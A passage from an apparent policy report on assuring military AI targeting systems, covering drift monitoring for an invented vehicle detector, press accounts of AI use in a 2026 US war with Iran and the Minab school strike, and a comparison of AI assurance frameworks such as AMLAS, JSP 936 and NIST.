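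EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports more of the answers, which date from the summer of 2025. Six of the ten respondents said their offices had identified their system's operational risks, and four said theirs had not. Ten systems are too few to represent the whole department, but a decision to accept the remaining risk means little if nobody has identified it. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know whether to expect it.

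## Observability: monitoring a model in use

After the hypothetical army has tested its detector and installed it in 60 ground stations, snow falls, lenses get dirty and the enemy buys new camouflage nets. The detector keeps running without an error message but misses more vehicles. A picture with no detection boxes looks the same whether the field is empty or the detector missed a tank. To notice the decline, the army needs records from each station and a way to find out what was really in the pictures.

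### What to record

Each station should write a log entry for every picture it processes. The right-hand column shows why no single signal is enough:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, or a summary such as brightness, blur and altitude | Snow, a dirty lens or a new camera | Whether the detector still finds vehicles |
| Outputs: the number, size and position of boxes | A sudden drop in detections | Whether the vehicles left or the detector began to miss them |
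| Confidence: the score of each box | Scores sliding towards the reporting threshold | Mistakes with high scores |
| Model version and settings | Whether a problem began with an update | A fault that every version shares |
| Operator corrections | False boxes, and missed vehicles that an analyst noticed | Vehicles that both the detector and the analyst missed |
| Hardware state: temperature, memory, processing time | An overheated processor that skips pictures | Errors in the model itself |
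| Age of any stored information the system uses | A record that nobody has checked for years | Whether the old record is still correct |

Suppose the number of detection boxes at one station halves overnight. If processing time has doubled, the station is probably skipping pictures. If the drop began within an hour of an update, engineers should examine the update. If the pictures have become much brighter, snow is a likely cause. If nothing else has changed, the enemy may have driven away.

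### Measuring drift

To detect drift, engineers compare recent inputs with the training data. One standard statistic is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones. Engineers divide a measurement into bands, work out the share of pictures in each band, and calculate:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

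The result is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. For the brightness of the invented army's pictures, the calculation might look like this:

| Brightness | Training pictures | This week's pictures | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Medium | 40% | 25% | 0.070 |
| Bright | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Very bright | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

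A PSI below 0.1 is commonly considered unimportant, and one above 0.25 is considered a large shift. These limits are conventions, and small samples can exceed them by chance. With ten bands and 50 independent pictures, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18. An hour of video may amount to fewer than 50 independent pictures because its frames are so alike.

A large shift does not necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. The brightness figures above, which give a statistic of 0.30, could come from a new camera with a longer exposure that leaves the vehicles as easy to see as before, or from snow that hides a fifth of them.

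Accuracy can also fall without any shift in the measured inputs. If the enemy covers its trucks with better nets, the model may miss more of them while the population stability index (PSI) for image brightness stays near zero. If the enemy puts out inflatable trucks, the model's detection boxes and confidence scores also look normal, but many of the boxes are wrong. Engineers can therefore use drift statistics to decide where to look, but they still need confirmed examples to measure recall.

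### What civilian teams monitor

Companies also have trouble monitoring models in use. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. They asked how the teams had learned of incidents and what information they had used to investigate them.

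Six of the seven groups tracked the overall pattern of their models' predictions, the most common signal. Five tracked summaries of the data entering the model. Faulty data caused the most trouble. One team noticed that its model was handling fewer requests and traced the drop to an input that had been arriving empty. Another discovered after a few months that one of its own filters had been removing a quarter of its data.

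The study found several gaps:

- Four groups lacked signals at the points where one team's work passed to another's. An alarm at the end of the pipeline then gave no hint of where the fault began.
- Five groups had no overall diagram of how data moved through their systems. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a fault to a changed setting.
- Teams recorded software versions and settings, but their tools did not automatically match a change in version with a change in the model's behaviour.
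- Confirmed outcomes arrived late or never. Some teams made predictions for a small group of cases without acting on them, to see what would have happened anyway. Others could not do this because of regulations or the possible losses.
- Teams could easily see that data had shifted but struggled to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They mostly asked colleagues who knew the business, and kept no systematic record of outside events.

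More alarms did not necessarily help, because many were false. One team reduced false alarms by raising an alarm only when two measurements shifted together, such as missing inputs and unusual predictions. When the same team retrained its model, the model would adapt to a temporary event in the training data and then perform worse once the event ended.

Leest and colleagues relied on practitioners' accounts and did not examine their dashboards or incident records. None of the organisations was military. But a targeting system may combine data from several agencies and contractors, so missing signals at handovers are likely to be at least as serious for an army.

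### Broken links, small disks and secret logs

A company can usually send all its logs to one data centre. Suppose a ground station processes 20,000 pictures a day at 5 megabytes each. Over a battlefield link of 256 kilobits per second, one day's data would take this long to send:

| What the station sends | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All the pictures | 100 gigabytes | 36 days |
| A 500-byte log entry for each picture | 10 megabytes | 5 minutes |
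| A summary with counts, scores and PSI values | 10 kilobytes | Less than a second |

The station should therefore calculate the summary itself and send it whenever the link works. It can delete most pictures after a few days to save space, but it should keep those an analyst corrected, those that scored near the threshold, and a small random sample. Without the random sample, engineers would see only unusual pictures and could not estimate how the detector performs on ordinary ones.

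When headquarters receives no reports from a station, the station may have failed, or it may be working well behind a jammed link. If the station numbers its log entries, headquarters can later see which ones are missing. Alarms must also work at the station itself, because the analysts there need a warning most when nobody else can reach them.

The logs are sensitive because they show where the drones flew and which vehicles the detector tends to miss. An enemy could use the record of missed vehicles to choose its camouflage. The army may therefore have to keep the logs on a classified network, where a supplier's engineers cannot read them without clearance. It could give the engineers a summary without locations or pictures, but they may be unable to diagnose a fault from that alone.

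The US Army was still working on common monitoring methods in late 2025. European Security & Defence reported that the contractor Parsons was researching standards for model monitoring with Linchpin and an Army research centre.

### Confirming what was really there

Even complete logs do not show how many vehicles the detector missed. Someone has to confirm what was on the ground, perhaps from a patrol, another sensor or a second analyst. Suppose the army confirms ten vehicles a day and wants to know whether recall has fallen from 90% to 80%. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, it needs:

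((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 69 vehicles

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop in recall. At ten vehicles a day, the army needs a week to gather a sample of 69. It could raise an alarm if the detector missed 12 or more of them. A detector with 90% recall would trigger the alarm about 4% of the time, and one with 80% recall about 75% of the time. The second figure is slightly below the 80% target because the formula is an approximation.

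Smaller or more local problems take much longer to find. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 253 vehicles, or 25 days. If only two of the ten daily confirmations come from snowy ground, a fall to 80% in snow takes five weeks to detect. If the ten confirmations are spread evenly over all 60 stations, a fault at a single station takes more than a year to detect. The army should therefore combine results from stations with the same version and similar conditions, and use hardware signals to look for faults at individual stations.

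If analysts check only the detector's boxes, they learn how many are false but nothing about the vehicles it missed. Searching for missed vehicles at random is slow. In the earlier example with 20,000 pictures and 100 vehicles, the detector misses nine, so an analyst would have to search about 2,100 pictures without boxes to find one.

The army could use its own vehicles to gather evidence with less effort. It knows where its trucks are, so whenever a drone flies over them, software can check whether the detector found them. This would quickly reveal a bad update or a dirty lens. The results would be weaker evidence of how well the detector finds enemy vehicles, which look different and whose crews try to hide them.

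### An enemy who changes its appearance

Bradley Boyd, the Hoover Institution fellow who warned that enemies would alter their signatures, drew a broader conclusion from this. He told European Security & Defence that the military focuses too much on capability (what it can do) and too little on capacity (how much it can do). A recognition model seems to provide capacity easily because the army can copy it onto every system. But once the enemy changes its appearance, every copy is out of date, and the army's capacity depends on how quickly it can update them all. Boyd would spend more on networks, power and computing, and less on new applications.

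Updating a model faster can raise average recall more than improving the model itself. Suppose the enemy changes its camouflage every four weeks, and each change cuts recall from 91% to 70% until an updated model arrives. If the army takes three weeks to notice the problem, retrain the model and deliver it, average recall is about 75%. Cutting the delay to one week raises the average to 86%. Keeping the three-week delay but improving recall by three percentage points in all conditions raises the average only to 78%.

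Boyd gave no measurements, and the network may not be the main cause of delay for every model. The compact detector takes 21 minutes to send over a slow link, whereas labelling 5,000 new pictures at one minute each takes 83 hours of work. For a small model, the army might gain more from faster labelling and testing. Boyd's point is stronger for large models and for units out of contact for weeks.

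### Alert, restrict, roll back, retrain

The army should agree on its responses before a problem occurs, because a unit in combat will be reluctant to give up a tool it relies on. US acquisition policy sets no threshold for retraining, so the contract or the approval has to. For the invented detector, the rules could be:

| Response | When to use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | PSI exceeds 0.25 and a second signal changes | Stations warn their analysts, and engineers investigate |
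| Restrict use | The detector misses at least 12 of 69 confirmed vehicles | Analysts search the affected pictures themselves, and nobody treats a picture without boxes as clear |
| Roll back | An earlier approved version does better on recent pictures | Stations return to that version |
| Retrain | No approved version is good enough | The army labels new pictures, then trains, tests and delivers a new version |

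The order puts the fastest and most easily reversed steps first. A commander can restrict use within minutes, while retraining may take weeks. The army should not wait for statistical proof if the danger is obvious. If a station misses three tanks in one morning, its commander should restrict the detector at once and investigate afterwards.

Suppose snow begins on a Monday, two weeks after the stations received version 1.5. The PSI for brightness rises to 0.30 and the scores fall, so the stations issue an alert. By the following Monday, the army has confirmed 69 vehicles, of which the detector missed 14. The army restricts the detector's use in snow. Engineers then run version 1.4 on the same pictures, and it misses 13. The update was therefore probably not the cause, and rolling back would achieve little.

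If version 1.4 had missed only six, rolling back would have been the right choice. Each station should keep the previous approved version on its own disk so that it can switch without a network connection. The software must still check the approved list before switching.

The engineers retrain the detector on a mixture of new snowy pictures and older ones. If they used only the new ones, the detector might get worse at finding vehicles in summer, much like the civilian model that adapted to a passing event. They test the new version in both seasons and send it to a few stations first. The restriction stays in force at each station until the new version has performed well there.

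### The Army's 2025 memo on its command system

Monitoring has to cover the users and the surrounding software as well as the model. In September 2025 an internal Army security memo, later obtained by the press, rated an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control "very high risk". It warned that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Without records of what users do, investigators cannot distinguish an intruder with a stolen login from an ordinary analyst, or tell who changed a model's settings or dismissed its warnings.

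Army officials said soon afterwards that they had dealt with the memo's most serious findings. By August 2026, when Axios reported on an exercise in the Mojave Desert, the system had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials said that every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the system, and that security teams kept scanning it while in use. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it.

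That is a clear improvement on having no view of users or software, although the evidence comes from the officials responsible. The Army does not appear to have published a list matching its fixes to the memo's findings. A false alarm could also trigger automatic isolation and remove a useful application in the middle of a battle. Some soldiers in the exercise lost access to parts of the system because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

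Security monitoring may not reveal that a model is failing. A detector that misses half the trucks still opens the usual files, uses the usual amount of memory and contacts the usual computers, so a security tool would detect nothing unusual.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military used AI on a much larger scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to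 strike each target and suggested routes and munitions.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The models have probably improved since then, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer figures or any measurements from the war.

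The military cannot always tell afterwards whether AI contributed to a strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) investigated a US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The strike was part of an operation against more than 85 targets, and Central Command's chief technology officer had said publicly that machine learning helped to identify them. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described.

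An armed force that logged which models and versions were used for each strike could have answered the question. Without such a log, it cannot compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI, or find other strikes that relied on a model it later finds to be faulty.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. An Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces.

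The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation into the Minab school strike by 26 November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. By July, lawmakers were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no publication before the elections on 3 November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Crust News (2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*).

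Accounts of the cause therefore rest mainly on unnamed officials. The most detailed account points to old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, says the US target database listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the site several times without updating the entry. The imagery they used was reportedly seven years old.

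Three sources told CNN that senior officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The unreleased review reportedly also blames reliance on Palantir's system and cuts to civilian-harm prevention staff (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026).

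Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools caused the mistake, and that Claude does not create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

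These accounts are largely compatible. Software can work as designed on a false record, and people can trust the result too much because the system is fast and usually right. If that is what happened in Minab, ordinary model monitoring would have shown little, because the inputs would have matched the database, the output would have looked like hundreds of others, and no drift statistic would have risen.

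| Reported failure | Could monitoring have shown it? | What would have helped more |
|---|---|---|
| The target record was years out of date | Only if the system tracked the age of its information | A recent image and a fresh check before any strike |
| The 2019 note was in an unconnected tool | No, because the note never reached the system | A link between the tool and the target database |
| Officials bypassed warnings | Yes, if the system logged each warning and who dismissed it | A rule that blocks a strike until someone resolves the warning |
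| People relied too much on the system | Partly, from the time spent on each target and the share of suggestions accepted | More time and staff for review |
| The military had cut civilian-harm staff | No | Restoring the staff |
| A model misidentified the building, which no public evidence shows | Possibly, if reviewers had corrected similar errors before | Tests on schools and other civilian buildings near bases |

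Tracking the age of information is the most promising of these measures because it takes few resources and requires no knowledge of what is on the ground. Some of the civilian teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed already watched for data tables that had not been updated. An alert that an image was seven years old could have prompted an analyst to check the site again. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor, and a Reuters investigation found that the school had had a public website for years (in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

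But an alert helps only if someone has the time and authority to act on it. If the CNN report is right, people did raise warnings about old intelligence, and an automatic alert might not have changed the outcome either. When a system proposes 1,000 targets in a day and a large share of the records are old, reviewers will also learn to dismiss alerts quickly. A requirement to recheck old records before a strike would be harder to ignore, although it would slow the campaign.

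Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not provide them. The invented army could ask for two such features in its contract: a block on any target whose supporting information is older than a set limit, and a permanent record of every warning an operator dismissed.

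## How these properties compare with other assurance frameworks

A block on old target records only works if someone has decided how old is too old. Someone must also decide who may dismiss a warning and how many mistakes are tolerable. The TORC properties provide evidence for these decisions but no rules for making them. Other frameworks provide some of these rules, but they differ in what they assure, what evidence they require, who judges it, and whether compliance is mandatory.

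### Principles of conduct

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, including the following four. The "responsible" principle requires personnel to use appropriate judgement and care and to remain answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use. The "equitable" principle commits the department to deliberate steps against unintended bias. A "reliable" system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life. A "governable" system does what its designers intended, and people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

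The fifth principle, "traceable", covers more than the T in TORC. It calls for auditable data sources, methods and documentation, and for "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how its developers made it, and how to operate it. The hypothetical army could fall short if its analysts did not know that nobody had tested the detector at night, even if it had a perfect record for each of its 200,000 training images.

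In a 2022 analysis for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco compared the five principles with a draft framework from the standards institute NIST. The closest NIST term to "traceable" was "transparency", which concerns how much information people can get about a system. The department can go further because it can order its people to learn that information. Probasco therefore asked which service members will qualify to use an AI system, and through what process. For the detector, the process might be a short course and a test on pictures in which the detector missed vehicles. The evidence would have to be a training record, because a hash or monitoring log would not cover users' training.

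Probasco would have kept "responsible" and "traceable" as specifically military terms and replaced the other three with narrower ones. "Reliable", for example, combines safety, security and effectiveness, which engineers have to test separately. The term also leaves out consistency over time. If a model that recognises missile carriers starts at 99.99% accuracy and slips to 98%, its error rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 50. Even "equitable" has an engineering meaning here, since a bias towards one region's camouflage may help in that region but do harm elsewhere.

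To put the principles into practice, the department's AI office, CDAO, released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. Besides the contract questions described earlier, Tradewind AI's copy includes questions about who labelled the data and how it was changed, whether a "traceability matrix" tracks model versions and their test results, and whether anyone has measured if users' confidence is justified. Johnson (2025), a slide deck by the department's head of Responsible AI, shows how staff can filter the questions by role or use a shorter set for rapid deployment. The toolkit also maps its questions to NIST's framework and to the military's system-safety standard.

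The program team answers these questions about its own work. CDAO calls the toolkit "a voluntary process" and warns in the accompanying risk guide that the guide's questions are neither go/no-go criteria nor an authority to operate. A team could therefore complete the toolkit, find a serious risk and field the system anyway. Tradewind AI describes a plan to develop the guide into a department-specific risk framework in fiscal 2024, but no such framework seems to have come out.

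The toolkit's standing is now less certain. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy redefined "Responsible AI" mainly as using models without ideological "tuning" or supplier limits on lawful military uses, and ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line. It neither repealed nor mentioned the five principles. But it strongly supported one TORC property, replaceability. The secretary used it to order program managers to enforce modular designs whose interfaces and documentation let a third party integrate a component without the main contractor's help. By contrast, much of the department's guidance on traceability remains optional.

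*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office this autumn and that its redesigned website names only two officials. The office promised that existing programs would continue without interruption, but outsiders can no longer easily see who is responsible for what.

NATO's six principles, from October 2021, closely resemble the American ones but begin with lawfulness, including compliance with international humanitarian law and human rights law. One principle, "explainability and traceability", again combines understanding with procedures for review. The principles are a baseline for member states and do not override their existing obligations. Each member can therefore decide what evidence is enough, so an ally may approve a model using different tests from one's own.

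In February 2023, NATO's Data and AI Review Board began developing a certification standard to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances". NATO expected to finish it by the end of that year (NATO, 2023). But NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 still listed assessment templates and a baseline recommendation for certification among the things to develop. No finished standard appears to be public.

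### AMLAS and the argued safety case

A set of principles leaves it to the reader to work out whether a particular model is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning: it states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The best-known method for writing one about a machine-learning model is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages:

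| Stage | What the team does | The invented detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Describes the system, its setting, and the harm the model could contribute to | An attack on a civilian bus that the detector has marked as a vehicle |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns the system's safety needs into measurable requirements for the model | 90% recall at every resolution from 5 to 15 cm per pixel |
| 3. Data | Specifies what the data must contain, then collects separate sets for training and testing | Buses, ambulances and tractors as well as military trucks |
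| 4. Learning | Trains the model and records the reason for each design choice | Why the detector reports boxes that score 0.50 or above |
| 5. Verification | Has independent testers check the requirements on data the developers have not seen | The army's own test with 2,000 vehicles |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model inside the system and checks that the assumptions hold in use | Recorded video through a ground station, and a warning if a picture was taken at night |

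The first stage would have exposed a problem in the invented army's requirements. The detector has only one class, "vehicle", so a box around a school bus counts as a success. Raising recall would produce more boxes around civilian vehicles, and the system would depend even more on analysts to reject them. The army could meet every numerical target in its contract without addressing this problem.

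Each stage produces part of the argument as well as records. Teams usually draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram with separate shapes for claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence. A test result supports the claim "the detector finds 90% of vehicles in this theatre" only if the test images resemble those from the theatre, the developers never saw them, and the stations run the version that passed. The diagram shows each of these conditions as a claim that needs its own evidence, so a missing condition is easier to notice.

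The stages form a loop, so if verification fails, the team may have to go back and collect more data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to models that learn by trial and error. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and minimizing its time in unsafe zones.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Markus Borg and colleagues, applies every stage of AMLAS to a camera system that detects pedestrians and brakes a car, producing 34 pieces of safety evidence. The system includes a monitor that checks for images unlike the training data, so that the car does not brake on an unreliable detection. The example shows that a team can complete the process, but the car drove only in a simulator under a narrow range of conditions. This makes it weak evidence of how much work a real targeting system would take, since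 that system would face much broader conditions and an enemy trying to cause errors.

AMLAS covers only the model. The same York program later published SACE, an eight-stage method for the whole system in its environment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS. For the detector, the SACE case would also cover the analysts, the commander and the target database. An army that wrote only the AMLAS part could have a sound argument about the detector without having any argument about the decisions that follow.

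AMLAS is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it. Britain's Ministry of Defence made parts of the same approach compulsory in November 2024, when it published Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The first part, a directive that the ministry's staff must follow, requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI, assess ethical risks, and manage AI systems from design to retirement.

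JSP 936 applies five principles from 2022, one of which, "understanding", resembles the part of the American "traceable" principle that concerns people. The ministry's older safety rules already require safety cases for military equipment, so JSP 936 adds AI to an established system in which named people accept risks. The weaknesses of JSP 936 are that the ministry enforces its own compliance and that suppliers have to comply only if their contracts require it.

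### Engineering processes

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a process that follows a system from an idea to use on the battlefield. An annex from May 2025 sets out ten levels, numbered 0 to 9, each ending with a review. The levels draw on technology readiness levels, a scale engineers have long used to judge how close an invention is to practical use.

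The evidence requirements become stricter at each level. Level 0 needs no data. At Level 1, researchers can use a small or synthetic sample, but they should already track versions of the code, models and datasets, because gaps in those records are hard to fix later. By Level 4, the proof of concept, the team must use real and representative data. At Level 5, it must explain which situations it chose to test and analyse the risks of those it left out. Levels 6 to 8 cover production software, integration with military systems, and trials of the system in its final form, and Level 9 covers monitoring.

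Several of these steps would help the invented army. Level 1 of the annex warns about hidden feedback loops, in which a system influences its own future training data. If analysts correct only the boxes they see, the retraining set will contain many examples of false boxes but few of missed vehicles, and the next version may miss even more vehicles.

At Level 7, it recommends metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's output responds as expected when its input changes. For example, if an engineer flips a picture from left to right, the detector should draw the same boxes in mirrored positions. The test needs no labels, so the army could run it on every picture it has. But a detector that missed the same truck in both pictures would pass.

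The annex also requires a system to go back to Level 7 or earlier after any change to a fielded component. A detector retrained for snow would have to repeat its integration tests. This is sensible, though an enemy who changes camouflage every four weeks would make it expensive unless the army automated the tests.

The process is not binding. The agency presents it in a collection of examples, gives no numerical limits for accuracy or harm, and does not name an official who must reject a system that fails a review.

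Aviation is closer to a binding standard. The G-34 committee of SAE International, an engineering society, is writing one with EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards. The document, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, was still in draft in 2025, so a program that wants to cite it should check whether a final version exists.

Existing aviation software rules call for engineers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement. Engineers cannot do this for 40 million weights, because no single weight has a meaning. The drafts therefore place more of the requirements on the data and the model's permitted operating conditions. They cover models that finish learning before installation and do not change in flight. Engineers then have to show that the version on the aircraft's computer reproduces the trained model's behaviour, exactly or within a stated tolerance. This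 kind of replicability differs from that of the five rebuilds described earlier, because engineers copy one trained model without retraining it.

Aviation also sets an explicit limit on tolerable harm. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would destroy the plane should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show this, since it would take about three billion failure-free hours. Regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system, and on backups that prevent one fault from causing a crash. A detector that misses one vehicle in ten could be part of such a system only if something else caught its errors.

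Even a finished standard would not automatically bind armies. Civil regulators first have to accept it as a way of meeting their rules, and military aviation authorities make their own decisions. The standard might not cover a ground station that analyses drone pictures.

### General risk and supply-chain frameworks

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The invented army would name the people responsible for the detector, list its uses and whom it could harm, measure those risks, and decide whether to reduce them, accept them or stop. The framework is voluntary and deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate, so two armies could follow it equally well and reach opposite decisions about the same detector.

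NIST added a profile for generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. None of these changes would affect how to measure a vehicle detector's performance.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is much narrower. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, which also released the model-signing library described earlier. Its best-developed part grades the evidence about how someone built a piece of software:

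- At Level 1, a record of the build exists.
- At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- At Level 3, the service also has stronger protections, which keep one build from affecting another and keep the signing keys away from the developers' own build steps.

SLSA version 1.2, from late 2025, added a separate track for source code. Armies can treat a training run as a build, in which case Level 3 would make it much harder for a developer to forge the training record. But batch C2, the images with unlabeled parked trucks, would pass even at the highest level because SLSA does not check labels. SLSA is voluntary unless a buyer requires a particular level.

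### What the frameworks cover and leave out

The frameworks have different purposes, so a high score on one is poor evidence about another:

| Framework | What it assures | Evidence | Who judges | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles and toolkit | Responsible conduct and design | Answers, data and model summaries, test records | Mainly the program itself | The principles are policy, the toolkit is voluntary |
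| NATO principles | Lawful and responsible use | Left largely to members | Each member, or NATO for its own systems | A political commitment |
| AMLAS | The safety of one model | An argument with supporting records | Whoever approves the system | No |
| JSP 936 | Dependable AI in British defence | Risk assessments and records through the system's life | Senior officers and risk owners | Yes, within the ministry |
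| European Defence Agency process | Readiness for the next stage | Tests and data for each level | Researchers, engineers and military reviewers | No |
| Draft aviation standard | Airworthiness | Requirements, data and verification records | Aviation authorities | Only if an authority accepts it |
| NIST framework | An organisation's handling of risk | The organisation's own measurements | The organisation | No |
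| SLSA | The origin of a software file | A signed build record | The buyer, often automatically | Only by contract |

The next table compares them with the properties in this report. "Partly" means that a framework covers the subject indirectly or without specific evidence. These ratings are approximate, especially for the unfinished aviation standard.

| Framework | Traceability | Observability | Replicability | Replaceability | Consumability |
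|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US principles and toolkit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| NATO principles | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| AMLAS | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| European Defence Agency process | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Draft aviation standard | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| NIST framework | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
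| SLSA | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |

Nearly all of the other frameworks cover traceability, but none clearly requires a second team to retrain the model and compare the results. An army that wants this test has to write it into the contract. Few frameworks other than the American ones cover replaceability, probably because a model can be safe even if its buyer can't change supplier.

The TORC properties have gaps of their own:

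| Framework | Tolerable level of harm | Lawful use | Human judgement | Argument from evidence to claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORC | No | No | No | No |
| US principles and toolkit | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| NATO principles | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMLAS | Partly, from the system's requirements | No | Partly | Yes |
| JSP 936 | Partly, through named risk owners | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| European Defence Agency process | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
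| Draft aviation standard | Yes, from aviation safety rules | No | Partly | Partly |
| NIST framework | No, each organisation decides | Partly | Partly | No |
| SLSA | No | No | No | No |

No framework in the table is complete. A practical combination for a targeting model would use AMLAS for the assurance argument, national rules such as JSP 936 for authority and law, and the TORC properties for much of the evidence. The Army's unfinished AI Layered Defense Framework could have helped decide how much of this each system needed.

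### A short safety case for the invented detector

Suppose the invented army approves the full detector for clear weather and open ground. It also sets a limit on harm: the ground stations together may wrongly nominate no more than one civilian vehicle a year as a military target. The main claim is that analysts can use the detector in these conditions without exceeding that limit. It depends on several smaller claims:

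| Claim | Evidence | Support from TORC |
|---|---|---|
| Every station runs the version that passed the tests | A hash and signature check at each start | Traceability |
| The training records are true | Five rebuilds with scores close to the delivered model's | Replicability |
| The model behaves on the station as it did in the laboratory | Matching boxes on 20 stored images | Consumability |
| The army will notice a decline and can change the model | Confirmed vehicles, and a practice swap | Observability and replaceability |
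| The detector finds at least 90% of vehicles | 1,235 found out of 1,300, so recall is probably at least 93.9% | Indirect: traceability identifies the file and the test images |
| Analysts recognise 98% of civilian vehicles | A trial with typical analysts on a full shift | None |
| A check against a second source stops 95% of the remaining errors | A trial with recent images from another sensor | None |
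| An authorised person makes a lawful decision about each attack | A legal review, and a demonstration that no output reaches a weapon directly | Indirect: observability shows who decided |
| Wrong nominations stay within the limit | A calculation from the two trials | None |

The TORC properties directly support four of the nine claims. All four could be true while the main claim is false. Suppose the detector marks 500 civilian vehicles a month, or 6,000 a year. If analysts recognise 98% of them, they mistake 120 for military vehicles. The second check stops 95% of these mistakes, which leaves:

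6,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 6 wrong nominations a year

This is six times the limit, so the army should not approve the system yet. Improving the detector's recall would not help. With the same analysts, the second check would have to stop more than 99% of their mistakes.

The calculation also assumes that the second check is independent of the analyst. If both rely on the same outdated target record, the check may stop nothing, and the total could approach 120 a year. According to press accounts, an outdated record in a shared database contributed to the Minab strike. A safety case should state this assumption so that a reviewer can challenge it.

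### How often organisations apply such frameworks

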